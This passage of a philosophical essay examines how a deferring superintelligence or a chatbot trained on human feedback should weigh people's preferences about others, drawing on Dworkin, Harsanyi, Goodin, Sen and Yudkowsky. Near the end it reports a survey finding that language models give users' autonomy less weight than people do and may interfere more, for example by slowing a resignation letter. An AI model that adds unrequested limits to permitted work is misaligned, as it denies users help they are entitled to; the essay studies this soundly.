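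Hart seems to be right that the arithmetic contains no double counting. That leaves Dworkin with the moral claim that nobody's share of medicine or schooling should depend on how many people like him. The orphan's case makes this claim attractive. But it is a claim about what equality requires, and Hart points out that Dworkin later described a conservative rival, on which a government treats people as equals by helping each of them live as a good person would want to live.

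### Altruists and abolitionists

The filter discards kind wishes as well as cruel ones. Suppose slavery supplies cheap cloth, harming each of 100 enslaved people by 1,000 units and benefiting each of 200,000 buyers by 1 unit. Another 150,000 people, who buy no cloth, each care 1 unit about ending it. If all preferences count, freedom wins by 250,000 to 200,000. If only personal preferences count, slavery wins by 200,000 to 100,000, because the abolitionists' preferences are filtered out. Actual slave societies also contained a great deal of racial contempt, which the filter would discard too, so it might often have helped the slaves, though not always.

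A reader of Dworkin's essay raised a milder version of the problem: welfare programmes and charity seem to depend on external preferences. Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books in July 1976 that such preferences aren't bad in themselves, and that nobody could be a liberal without having some. He objects only to justifying a policy by how many people hold them. A welfare programme may be justified because it satisfies more personal preferences than the alternatives, or because fairness requires it whatever people prefer. Either way, its merits don't depend on how popular the programme is.

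Dworkin doesn't rely only on counting preferences. He also accepts "ideal" arguments, which appeal directly to a principle such as equality. He uses one to distinguish Sweatt's case from that of Marco DeFunis, the white applicant in his essay's title. The University of Washington law school rejected DeFunis in 1970. It applied less exacting standards to some minority groups and would have admitted him if he had belonged to one of them. Dworkin thinks the school could defend this policy on the ground that a more equal society is better even if its citizens prefer inequality. Texas could not defend segregation this way. An official who used Dworkin's scheme could abolish slavery by the same kind of argument, without counting abolitionists' preferences.

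A deferring superintelligence can't do this, because it takes its goals from people's combined preferences and has no ideals of its own. It can learn what justice requires only from people who care about justice, and the filter removes those people's opinions about it. If it used Dworkin's filter without his ideal arguments, it would act more selfishly than the people it served.

The infant who may have no wish to grow up is a smaller case of the same kind. Once the system has discarded everyone else's wish that the child become an adult, only the infant's own wants remain. To get the right answer, the designers would have to credit the child with the preferences it will have later, which requires a judgment about the child's good that the filter doesn't provide.

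### White classmates for himself

Dworkin saw that some preferences are hard to classify as personal or external. A white student who wants only white classmates can call this a personal preference, since it concerns the company he will keep for three years. But Dworkin calls it "parasitic" on external preferences, because a student usually wants this out of contempt for black people or a belief in segregation. If the filter lets such preferences through, Texas can rebuild its whole case from what white students want in their classmates and white lawyers want in their colleagues.

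The same contempt can lie behind a policy that sounds neutral. Suppose Texas argues that segregated factories produce more, because prejudiced workers cooperate better in them, and that the extra wealth pays for the food and housing everyone wants. The preferences for food and housing are personal, yet black workers lose their jobs because of what others think of them. Dworkin's test is whether the policy would still have been justified if the prejudice had not existed. He thinks nobody can show this where prejudice is widespread, so he rejects every argument from preferences for putting the targets of that prejudice at a disadvantage.

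A policy can pass this test even if it hurts black workers most. Dworkin considers a government that lets unemployment rise to control inflation. Employers will dismiss black workers first, but the case for the policy doesn't rely on prejudice. It may still be unjust for other reasons.

Dworkin wrote his blanket rule for officials who could not see into voters' minds. A superintelligence might be able to work out what the white student would want if he had no contempt for anybody. But if he had grown up without the prejudices of his time and place, he would have had other friends and tastes, and the system would have to decide how much of him to change. It would also have to apply the same test to less offensive wishes, such as an elderly immigrant's wish for neighbours who speak her language, or some black clients' preference for black lawyers, which Dworkin lists as at least partly external.

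Chang thinks that Dworkin goes too far in discarding personal preferences that rest on external ones. Dworkin had written that a preference for having less of a good so that others can have more is also parasitic and shouldn't count. Chang imagines an ascetic who lives frugally so that others can have more, and environmentalists who enjoy recycling because they believe in it. If their convictions don't count, a planner should treat their way of life as a distortion and try to get the ascetic to consume more, even by force if the drawbacks of coercion are small enough, which is hardly liberal.

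Chang would count a conviction, whatever its origin, only when it governs the life of the person who holds it. If some people find pornography immoral, their wish not to encounter it counts as a reason to restrict public displays, but their wish to keep it out of other people's homes doesn't count. This rule protects the ascetic, but the white student can say that he too is only describing the life he wants. Unlike the ascetic, he can have that life only if somebody else stays away. Chang would also refuse to count any interest based on unequal concern for others, which seems to exclude the student's wish. But then the system is judging wishes by their motives, which raises other difficulties.

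### Chang's peace with the Pareto principle

Even if the system could sort every preference correctly, the filter would still conflict with the Pareto principle. In the book case, it gives the book to the lewd man, although both men would rather the prude read it. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell claimed more generally that anyone who gives weight to fairness, and not only to how well off each person is, must sometimes favour a policy that makes everybody worse off.

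Chang answers with a procedure in which the filter sets a starting point that people can leave by agreement. In outline, it works as follows for a finite set of options:

1. Find the option that is best when only personal preferences count.
2. Check whether everyone prefers some other option, this time counting all their preferences, including the nosy ones. If there is no such option, stop.
3. If there are some, keep only those, find the best of them by personal preferences, and check again.

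In the book case, the procedure starts with the lewd man reading and ends with the prude reading. Chang then adds a fixed sum of money for the two men to share, and supposes that the lewd man, out of malice, also wants the prude to be poor. If both men get the same satisfaction from money, and each extra pound adds less than the last, the filter splits the sum equally. Both men agree to change who reads the book, but the prude won't agree to take less money, so the equal split stays. If the system added up all their preferences instead, the lewd man would get more than half because of his malice.

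Chang thinks the reasons for excluding external preferences apply only when somebody has to make a sacrifice to satisfy them. If everyone gains, there is no loss to justify. Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that external preferences would count towards a change that benefits everybody, even if one person gains only a penny, but would stop counting if she lost a penny instead. Chang replies that whether someone loses is exactly what matters.

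The procedure gives a consistent ranking that obeys the Pareto principle, but it has the same drawback as Gibbard's remedy, under which Edwin kept his right only if the judge was unavailable. Chang accepts that, under the procedure, the prude doesn't have to read the book if it is in a language the lewd man can't read, but does have to if the lewd man finds a dictionary.

It also reconciles the Pareto principle with Chang's liberalism rather than with Sen's. Chang starts by maximizing the total satisfaction of personal preferences, which guarantees nobody a private choice. Suppose Angelina wants to marry Edwin entirely for her own sake, and her wish is stronger than his wish to stay single. Her preference passes the filter and outweighs his, so the collective choice is marriage unless the designers add a separate right to refuse. Hart had warned that utilitarian arguments can lead to illiberal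 results even after external preferences are excluded.

In a large population the second step would rarely change anything. Chang expects that almost any departure from the starting point will displease someone, even if only someone who believes in the filter on principle. If the 102 mildly nosy people were the whole world, his procedure would paint all their bedrooms white, since everyone would prefer that. One more resident who thought people should choose their own walls would keep the bedrooms pink. Chang therefore suggests following the filter in practice unless an improvement for everyone is easy to find. A superintelligence could search for such improvements much more easily than a government could, and could often arrange small payments that would leave someone who would have lost from a change better off.

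### Sorting eight billion people's wishes

A superintelligence using the filter would have to decide what each preference is about. Dworkin defines a personal preference as one for a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, but Chang notes that he doesn't say what a good is. If living in a decent town is a good, Cleo's wish that nobody in it have a pink bedroom is a preference for her own enjoyment, and the filter removes nothing. Chang suggests that Dworkin may mean only sensory or physical experiences. On that definition, a woman's wish that her husband not deceive her is external if she never finds out, though most people would think the deception was her business.

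The system would also have to divide most wishes into a personal part and a part about other people. A mother wants her daughter to recover for the daughter's sake, and also because she would miss her. Only the second reason is personal, though the mother has probably never separated the two. Ben may dislike seeing pink from the courtyard and also dislike the thought of Ada enjoying it. The system would have to estimate how much of his opposition would remain if he knew nothing about who lived there, and Ben would have a strong incentive to say he objected only to the view.

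The designers might hope to limit the harm from mistakes by giving external preferences a small weight instead of none. Chang explains why this fails against a large enough majority. If the system divides everyone's external preferences by 1,000, then 8 billion people who each care 1 unit still contribute 8 million units, which outweighs one person's own stake of 1 million. The same problem arises with any weight above zero if the majority is large enough, so a filter that reliably protects a minority of one has to ignore external preferences completely, including the abolitionists'.

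The system can't get the filter from the people it defers to, at least if it applies the filter to their votes. A wish that the system ignore bigots or listen to altruists is mostly a wish about how it should treat other people, so it wouldn't count in a vote held under the filter. Each person's vote would reflect only what she stood to gain or lose. If humanity voted without the filter, Ada's neighbours could vote to have their wishes about her counted again, just as they could vote to remove her walls from a list of private matters.

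## Malicious wishes, and what people would want on reflection

A filter that discards every preference about other people discards the abolitionists' preferences along with the bigots'. A designer might prefer a narrower filter that discards only vicious wishes, most plainly sadistic ones. Suppose 15,000 people would each gain 1 unit of pleasure from watching a torturer burn a man called Oscar, who would lose 10,000 units. The burning would win a majority vote by 15,000 to 1, and it would raise total satisfaction by 5,000 units. A rule that lets any objector block a change would protect Oscar, but if the burning had already begun, the same rule would let one sadist block the rescue.

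The English utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare thought such cases too fanciful to worry about. Chang reports that Hare conceded that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to prevail if it were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, but thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had so strong a desire. Chang replies that no one's desire has to be that strong if there are enough Nazis for each victim. The economist John Harsanyi, another utilitarian, had already made this point about Hare's theory in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988). A superintelligence could easily reach enough people. If it broadcast the burning to eight billion people, each would need to enjoy it by only slightly more than one 800,000th of a unit.

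Hare also hoped that people would give up harmful pleasures if institutions kept frustrating those pleasures. Chang objects that this makes the wrongness of genocide depend on whether the killers' tastes can change, which is no more plausible than making it depend on how many killers there are.

Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games, including one called Joy of Destruction, in which some players choose to make others worse off even at a cost to themselves. Unlike people who pay to punish a cheat, these players aren't enforcing a norm. Destroying a stranger's winnings is much milder than wanting to watch him burn, but the games suggest that spite isn't always motivated by self-interest.

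A superintelligence might try to please the crowd without hurting anybody by staging a perfect imitation of Oscar's agony, which would work if the crowd wanted only an experience. But Harsanyi argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that people also want things to happen in the world, not just to believe they have happened. Someone who wants love and success doesn't want a convincing illusion of them. Likewise, a sadist may want Oscar to actually suffer, and if the system defers to his preferences and not only to his pleasure, the imitation isn't enough.

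### Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill

In a 1977 paper reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Harsanyi proposed leaving the sadist's wish out of the sum. He held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for her, but he distinguished the preferences she shows in her behaviour from her "true" ones. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. If some of the crowd want Oscar to burn only because they wrongly believe that he killed a child, their wish drops out at this stage.

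Harsanyi also removed some true preferences, namely sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought a utilitarian's reason to care about other people's preferences is goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards a sadist may oblige us to feed him, but it cannot oblige us to help him hurt Oscar. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, though "not with his whole personality", so his wishes about his own dinner and health still count.

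This argument is better than an appeal to disgust at sadism, because it is based on the purpose of counting preferences. But it applies to a deferring superintelligence only if the designers chose deference out of goodwill. Yudkowsky's and Gabriel's arguments rest on fairness instead. A sadist could reply that a procedure that is fair between rival values should include his. Designers who defend deference as fair need a separate reason to leave him out.

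Harsanyi also had no test for where to draw the boundary. He regrets that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, gave no clear criterion for telling them apart. Harsanyi later excluded all preferences about other people, which is in effect Dworkin's filter.

Harsanyi needed the wider exclusion because the argument from goodwill covers far more than the four vices on his list. Suppose a devout man wants Oscar to fast, for reasons other than malice. Goodwill towards the devout man gives us no more reason to starve Oscar than goodwill towards the sadist gives us to burn him. The wider exclusion is also easier to apply, since nobody has to find out what the devout man feels. It discards Oscar's mother's wish for his safety too, but that does no harm here, because Oscar's own pain settles the matter once the crowd's pleasure is excluded.

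The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues instead that society should ignore a concern for other people, whether kind or malicious, when it isn't part of the person's own welfare. His rule would discard the wish of someone who wants Oscar to suffer but gains nothing from it. It seems to count the crowd's pleasure, which is part of their welfare, so Oscar would still burn.

Sen and Williams ask how far one can redefine "utility" and still call the resulting theory utilitarianism. A designer who removes first mistaken wishes, then malicious ones, and finally all wishes about others faces a similar question about whether the system still defers to people.

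### Before the count or after it

Robert Goodin's 1986 essay *Laundering preferences* distinguishes output filters from input filters. An output filter removes certain options however many people want them, as constitutional rights usually do. An input filter excludes certain preferences from the count. If Oscar has a right against torture, which is an output filter, the system can add up the crowd's pleasure, find that burning him scores highest, and then rule it out, whereas an input filter would leave the crowd's pleasure out of the sum.

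Nobody burns Oscar in either case, but Goodin thinks the difference matters because a state also shows people respect or disrespect through its attitudes and motives. A government that treats the crowd's pleasure as a real consideration has insulted Oscar even if it spares him. The difference is also practical for a superintelligence. If it has only an output filter, the crowd's pleasure still counts in its choice among the remaining options, so it will tend to favour whatever treatment most hurts Oscar and amuses the crowd without technically violating his right. An input filter prevents this, but it may misclassify a wish. Goodin allows that output filters can be a useful second line of defence.

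Goodin wants to justify laundering by appealing to people's own preferences. Suppose a man in the crowd wishes he didn't enjoy cruelty. Ignoring his enjoyment then respects his preference about his own preferences. People may also agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if others do the same, which Goodin calls reciprocal forbearance.

Reciprocal forbearance doesn't help Oscar much. Goodin admits that majorities will never need the forbearance of some persistent minorities, and he explains the majorities' tolerance by moral principle instead. Even people who might be the victim could accept the cruelty. Suppose all 15,001 people, including Oscar, like such spectacles, and the system picks the victim by lot. Each person has a 1 in 15,001 chance of losing 10,000 units of satisfaction, and otherwise gains 1. Each person's expected gain is about a third of a unit, so people who cared only about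 their expected satisfaction would agree to the draw.

Goodin also adapts an argument of Hegel's, which he takes from the philosopher Jon Elster, that a master can't get recognition from a slave he treats as a thing. Goodin argues that a sadist finds it more satisfying to kick a man than a dog because society recognises the man's greater dignity. The sadist's pleasure therefore depends on public respect for human dignity, and Goodin concludes that policymakers honour his deeper preference by upholding that respect. But this argument doesn't seem to protect every individual, because the sadist needs society to respect people in general, which it can do while making an exception of Oscar.

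Goodin's observation that people launder their own preferences when they make decisions together is more useful. Nobody at a public meeting can comfortably argue for burning Oscar by saying they would enjoy it. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would. Community-oriented values became more important as the deliberations went on. A superintelligence that read people's wishes directly from their minds would bypass this process and pick up wishes they would never defend aloud. If it counted all wishes equally, it could be a worse guide to what a community stands for than a show of hands.

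### The fanatic without malice

Suppose that only 3,000 of the 15,000 are sadists. The other 12,000 share a religious belief that burning a heretic saves his soul. They take no pleasure in it, and some of them weep. Oscar's sister is one of them. She wants him to burn because she loves him and believes he will otherwise suffer something worse for eternity.

Harsanyi's original filter removes the 3,000 sadists but leaves the believers. If each believer's wish has a strength of 1 unit, the burning still wins by 12,000 units to 10,000. The sister acts out of love, so no test for malice would exclude her wish. Oscar suffers as much as he would if the sadists burned him, and the believers may be harder to deter because they think they are helping him.

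A filter for bad motives can also remove reasonable demands. Harsanyi's list of such motives includes envy and resentment. If Oscar survives, he may well want a court to jail the people who burned him, partly out of resentment. Poor people may support a fair tax partly because they envy the rich. A system that discounted these wishes would favour people whose circumstances let them stay calm about injustice. It could separate the resentful part of Oscar's wish from the part that concerns justice, but then it would have to judge which punishments are just.

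The believers could also be wrong about their own motives. In his later paper, Harsanyi calls some preferences spurious, including those people have talked themselves into because they seem fashionable or sophisticated. In the same way, a man may have convinced himself that he acts from duty when he really enjoys the fire. A superintelligence might detect this, but that would not help with the sister's preference, because she is sincere.

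### What Yudkowsky would extrapolate

The sister's demand rests on a belief about what happens to heretics after death. If the belief is false, a system could set her demand aside by asking what she would want if she knew the truth. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition applies this kind of extrapolation to everybody's wishes, without sorting them into good and bad. It asks what each person would want if she knew more, thought faster, were more the person she wishes she were, and had grown up further together with everybody else.

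Yudkowsky illustrates the third with a man called Fred, who wants to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Yudkowsky supposes that we can look inside Fred's mind, where we find that he simply hates Steve and has made up the rest. But Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If we work out how he would feel with less hatred, we find that he would be horrified by his earlier wish, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred wants. This is Goodin's point about preferences for preferences, applied to a mind that the system can inspect.

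Yudkowsky judges how reliable such conclusions are by their distance, spread and muddle. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. Fred's extrapolated wish is at a medium distance, because he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious to him. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, and muddle is how far it contradicts itself. A man who refuses to discuss whether he might be wrong, but would be indignant if he turned out to be, has a muddled wish.

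The system acts where extrapolated wishes agree strongly and without much muddle, spread or opposition. Yudkowsky calls this agreement coherence and distinguishes it from a simple majority vote. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might give way to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Where humanity's future depends on decisions it has not yet made, the system should leave the options open. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should fail visibly and safely.

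These rules would help Oscar against a mildly entertained crowd, but they wouldn't settle Sen's paradox, because a thoughtful, well-informed prude may still rank the outcomes as he did before.

### Easier to block than to impose

Yudkowsky writes, "It should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence." Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about, and as a wish becomes more distant or muddled, its power to impose things should fade faster than its power to forbid them. If our remote descendants would love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying it.

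This seems to favour Oscar, whose friends want to prevent something. But many nosy wishes are also wishes to prevent something. The prude wants nobody to read a book, and Ada's neighbours want no pink on her bedroom walls. Yudkowsky adds that people need less consensus when the range of futures they want to avoid is narrower, and a ban on pink in one bedroom is very narrow. If the only paints are pink and white, the ban has the same effect as an order to use white. A rule that makes prohibition easy protects private choices only if it also exempts them from prohibition.

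The asymmetry isn't a firm part of the published proposal either. A few pages later, Yudkowsky says he had confused designing a starting procedure for finding out what humanity wants, which he calls the initial dynamic, with describing a pleasant world to live in. He moves the rules about coherence and influence into the description of the pleasant world, and allows them in the initial dynamic only if they don't make it too hard to replace. He worries that a requirement to compromise would be almost impossible to remove, since people would have to compromise on how to remove it. In a later answer, he says he wouldn't object to a procedure that kept people's nearer wishes from interfering with the vetoes of their more distant selves. His proposal therefore allows easier blocking but doesn't guarantee it.

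### A planet that is mostly unkind

Yudkowsky considers extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred. He rejects this because somebody would have to decide that compassion is good and hatred bad. That judgement comes from a human mind, and he would rather have the system extrapolate people's ability to make it than build in his own answer.

Yudkowsky accepts that his proposal could go badly. Suppose only 20 per cent of people are nice, or would become nice on reflection, and the other 80 per cent are what he calls bastards. They wouldn't vote for their own misery, but they might vote for a rule that lets people do whatever they like with their own computers, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. None of the voters would suffer, and the victims would have no vote because they wouldn't exist yet. The 80 per cent might also exclude everybody else from the procedure.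 He calls this "a real possibility" under the proposal as it stands.

Yudkowsky still refuses to write in a bill of rights. He thinks that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong, and that enforcing a right the majority doesn't recognise would let the programmers rule everybody else. He guesses that humanity's first act would be to adopt such a bill for itself. He does allow an off switch, possibly controlled by a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. If the first attempt at deference failed, he would let the programmers try again, up to a limit of about three tries, perhaps using an input filter that gives an idealised human an initial push towards altruism.

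He also gives a reason to expect the system to find kindness. Hatreds tend to cancel out, since Israelis who hate Palestinians face Palestinians who hate Israelis, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who love everyone, add up. But hatreds cancel only when they are mutual. If 15,000 people all hate Oscar, their wishes add up too, and Oscar can't cancel them alone. Societies have often united against a small group that was not comparably hostile to them.

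### Whether cruelty survives reflection

Optimists about reflection think that hostile values mostly rest on error, and that people who now advocate endless torture would not endorse it after thinking it through. The believers who want to burn Oscar are a good example. If their religion is false, knowing more should remove their reason for wanting this. Other hatreds have causes that people would probably discount if they noticed them. Harsanyi's later paper describes how a largely unconscious learning process can make someone resent a stranger because his accent recalls a bad teacher. Yudkowsky adds that moral ideas have improved greatly over a few thousand years, and that most people seem to want to be better than they are, though he calls his own evidence for this worthless.

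The sadists are a more difficult case because they aren't making a mistake that more knowledge would correct. They came to watch because they know that fire hurts. If one of them wishes he were kinder, as Fred does, reflection can build on that wish. But someone may wish to be harder than he is. In 1943 Heinrich Himmler praised SS officers for having stayed hard while they carried out mass murder, as if their pity were a weakness they had overcome. Extrapolating a man like that into the person he wishes he were could make him crueller.

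Harsanyi's two papers also count against relying on reflection alone. In 1977 he thought antisocial preferences might very well be a person's true ones, formed with full information and careful reasoning, so he excluded them separately. In the later paper, he considers a drug addict who weighs the facts carefully and decides not to break his habit, and concludes that this must count as the addict's informed preference. A sadist who weighed the facts as carefully would pass the same test.

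Nobody has extrapolated what people would want on reflection, so the evidence on both sides is indirect. The money-burning games measure what people do in a few minutes, and the history of moral progress concerns people who argued under ordinary human conditions. Fanatics may also accept reflection for the wrong reason, which is that they expect to win. The terrorists in Yudkowsky's thought experiment would ask him to extrapolate far enough for everybody to accept Islam.

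The danger from a surviving minority of sadists depends on how the system combines wishes. If it also counts kind people's wishes, a few thousand sadists will achieve nothing against billions who would hate to see Oscar burn. The sadists are far more dangerous if each participant has something to bargain with, as in the parliamentary version of Yudkowsky's proposal, or if a filter has removed the kind people's wishes and let some of the cruel ones through.

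A designer could combine reflection with an output rule against torture. The rule would protect Oscar if reflection didn't work as the optimists hope, and if it did, hardly anyone would want what the rule forbids. Yudkowsky's worry about getting rights wrong applies less to one narrow rule than to ten broad ones. The Last Judge is a weaker safeguard, because the judge gives a single yes or no to the entire future and could easily miss what was happening to Oscar in a mostly good world. But an output rule would require the designers to define torture themselves. Their definition would have to allow painful surgery, cover minds that someone creates on his own computer, and stay in force even if most of humanity disagreed on reflection.

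## Two raters and one chatbot: the paradox in training on human feedback

Companies already train chatbots on what some people prefer, though nobody has built a system that extrapolates what humanity would want. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores predict an even split, and in the standard version a gap of 1 predicts that about 73 per cent will pick the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour.

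Raters disagree, but each answer gets only one score, so the training has to settle their disagreements. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a "hidden ballot". *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, given unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers as the Borda count does. An answer does well if it would usually beat a randomly drawn alternative, which favours bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate. In the book case, the Borda count chose the outcome in which the prude reads the book, against both men's private choices.

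### Mishra's two raters

Abhilash Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Sen's theorem to this kind of training. Two raters, A and B, judge three answers to a question about a political party. The answers are that the party is fascist, that it is not, and, as a neutral option, that its agenda is too complicated for either label.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Best | neutral | denial |
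| Second | accusation | neutral |
| Worst | denial | accusation |

Rater A is strongly against the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal a political bias. Rater B doesn't mind taking sides. Mishra lets B's preference count in the choice between the accusation and the neutral answer, arguing that nobody should force A to reveal an opinion. B's preference also counts in the choice between the denial and the neutral answer, because B feels strongly. Mishra concludes that respecting these choices conflicts with the Pareto principle.

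It doesn't, because B is now decisive over both pairs. The collective ranking is B's own, with the denial first, the neutral answer second and the accusation last. This is consistent with the only unanimous preference, which is for the neutral answer over the accusation. Perhaps Mishra meant A to settle the first pair, but A also prefers the neutral answer, so the ranking would be the same.

A loop appears if A is decisive between the accusation and the denial, and B is decisive between the denial and the neutral answer. A ranks the accusation above the denial, B ranks the denial above the neutral answer, and both rank the neutral answer above the accusation. No other way of assigning each rater a different pair produces a loop from these rankings.

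The faulty example doesn't affect the theorem, which covers any rule for combining raters' rankings. But Mishra also claims more than the theorem supports, concluding that any AI trained this way "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension." Sen didn't show that any particular group of users will have the preferences that lead to the paradox.

### Whose answer it is

Sen's rights cover pairs of states that differ only in one person's own affairs, but a shared chatbot gives its answer about the party to everyone who asks. A's private choice is whether to disclose A's own politics, and the chatbot's answer doesn't disclose them unless somebody publishes the ratings. In the repaired example, A would decide whether the chatbot accuses or clears a party in front of strangers, which is hard to call a private choice. A rater who can't bear to contribute to the accusation can decline the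 work, whatever rule the developers use to combine ratings.

A better example from Mishra is a student who uses a chatbot in class and would rather not encounter language she considers racist. What she reads is plausibly her own business. But suppose a classmate studying segregation wants the original speeches uncut. If one chatbot must treat them alike, both students have the same claim over the same setting and want opposite things. This contradiction arises without the Pareto principle, because the students disagree about something they share, as Ada, Ben and Cleo did about the courtyard.

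Sen's conflict appears once a chatbot can give each user a different answer, because a social state then includes what each user reads. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, includes an exercise in constructing such a case, in which each user decides their own feed. Suzumura's version of the book case, in which each man has his own copy, becomes another example if we replace the copies with two chatbots, each of which writes explicit stories only when its owner enables them.

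### Ratings are mostly nosy

A rater who compares two answers is usually judging what a stranger should read, so most ratings express nosy preferences. If developers applied Dworkin's filter and kept only what raters wanted for themselves, they would have little left to train on.

Filtering out all nosy preferences would be a mistake, as Stanford's list of such preferences in AI systems shows. The list includes not wanting others to see instructions for building a bomb, not wanting a system to disclose other people's personal data, and not wanting AI to deceive its users. Suppose one man asks for bomb instructions and a thousand raters think the chatbot should refuse. Only his preference concerns his own reading, so a filter that counts only preferences of that kind would give him the instructions.

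The neighbours' own preference for not being blown up would pass the filter, but the ratings record only that someone preferred the refusal, which could be out of fear of an explosion or contempt for the person asking. A superintelligence that could work out who the instructions would probably harm could count those people's interests directly and ignore what the raters think the man should read. Developers who have only the ratings can't do that, and if they discarded the nosy ones, they would lose much of their evidence of danger.

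According to Stanford, refusing to explain how to synthesise drugs is paternalistic if the aim is to protect the user and nosy if the aim is to protect others, and in practice it often does both. (The chapter uses "nosy" more narrowly here than in its own list, which includes paternalism.) The chapter recommends letting users override paternalistic interventions. This suits a man who wants to take a risk with his own body, but nobody would extend it to the bomb. When a refusal serves both purposes, developers must judge how much of the danger falls on other people before deciding whether to allow an override.

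### One model for many values

Since 2023, researchers have learned a good deal about how training combines preferences, but less about whose business an answer is. Halpern and colleagues report that training can reverse a unanimous preference. A real reward model must score answers that nobody has rated, so it calculates scores from features that answers share instead of scoring each answer independently. For example, if raters generally prefer longer answers, a crude model that looks only at length learns to reward length. Even if every rater prefers a 90-word answer to a 100-word version with a false sentence added, the model scores the longer version higher.

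Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that such reversals can occur in a broad class of training methods whose scores are weighted sums of features, and others have since extended the result to more flexible models. The proofs construct examples of reversals but don't estimate how common they are. Such a system can violate the Pareto principle without protecting anyone's private choice.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues on when majority cycles become almost certain. One response to such cycles, Nash learning from human feedback, drops the single score and trains the chatbot to give a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in majority comparisons. If three answers form an evenly balanced cycle, the chatbot gives each a third of the time. But this method doesn't protect private choices either. In the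 book case it would never let the lewd man read the book, because both men prefer that the prude read it instead and every other comparison is a tie. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), some of the work connecting such methods to social choice is still at the preprint stage.

*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites Sen, but its proof relies only on disagreement between groups. Each group marks every possible action as acceptable or unacceptable, and a model is universally aligned if every group accepts everything it might do. The paper assumes that some action is acceptable to one group and not to another, and concludes that no model can satisfy everyone. That assumption is too weak, because a different action might be acceptable to all, as the neutral answer might be to A and B. The conclusion follows only if no action is acceptable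 to all the groups, and assuming that is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion.

Their result about compromise is more informative. Suppose each group gets satisfaction of 1 from its own preferred answer and 0.1 from any other, and needs at least 0.4 on average. With three groups, a model that gives each group's answer equally often satisfies them all, since each averages exactly 0.4. With a fourth group, the average falls to 0.325 and the model satisfies none of them.

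### A chatbot for each user

To avoid the paradox, Mishra proposes aligning each model narrowly, with the preferences of a particular group. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for adapting to individuals. Halpern and colleagues explain that a separate model for each person would need too much data, so developers adjust a shared model using a short description of the user's tastes, which can be estimated from a handful of ratings. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) found that giving a model the user's value profile improved the fit for every value priority tested, though the fit remained worse for some than for others.

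Sen's theorem still holds under tailoring. The designers respect the private choices of the prude and the lewd man but disregard the wish they share, so they give up the Pareto principle in these cases. For explicit stories, that seems a small loss. A superintelligence could also give Ada, Ben and Cleo a chatbot each, but it couldn't tailor the courtyard they share, because tailoring requires that people can have different things.

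Suitable models also have to exist. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) put the same ten dilemmas to 1,649 American adults and to versions of leading language models, 23 of which they used in the main comparison. Each dilemma set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user with little savings has had a bad day at work and wants a letter resigning immediately. The AI can write the letter, or first discuss the user's finances and alternatives.

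Autonomy was the top value for 19 per cent of participants and helpfulness for 18 per cent, but no model ranked either first. In five of the six model families, newer versions gave autonomy less weight than older ones. In a dilemma about satire, 74 per cent of participants chose autonomy and most of the models didn't. These percentages are rough because they come from a company's preprint that used only one dilemma for each pair of values. But they suggest that the models may be more inclined to interfere than the people who use them.

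The proposed remedy is more doubtful. Mitic and colleagues calculate that two hypothetical models, one that cares only about honesty and one that cares only about autonomy, would serve people better than all 23 existing ones, cutting the average shortfall from 0.140 to 0.074. But their formula measures each person's welfare only by how well the model she uses matches her values. A model that cared only about autonomy would give the bomb-maker his instructions, and the formula would not count his neighbours' losses. The paper discusses having the models share safety measures to save money, but the formula can't determine what those measures should forbid.

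The participants also may not have been describing the model they want for themselves, because the resignation dilemma is about how an AI should treat somebody else. A participant might want the chatbot to write her own letter at once but to slow a stranger down.

### When one user's answer affects another

Advocates of tailored models usually want limits on them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* says the models should be "bounded enough to preserve universal standards", and Habib and colleagues call for "principled customization bounds" but don't work out what these would be. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), which tests ways of fitting a model to each user's tolerance for toxic language, notes that permissive settings may amplify abuse, while strict ones may suppress dialect, replies to hate speech, and slurs that their targets have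 reclaimed.

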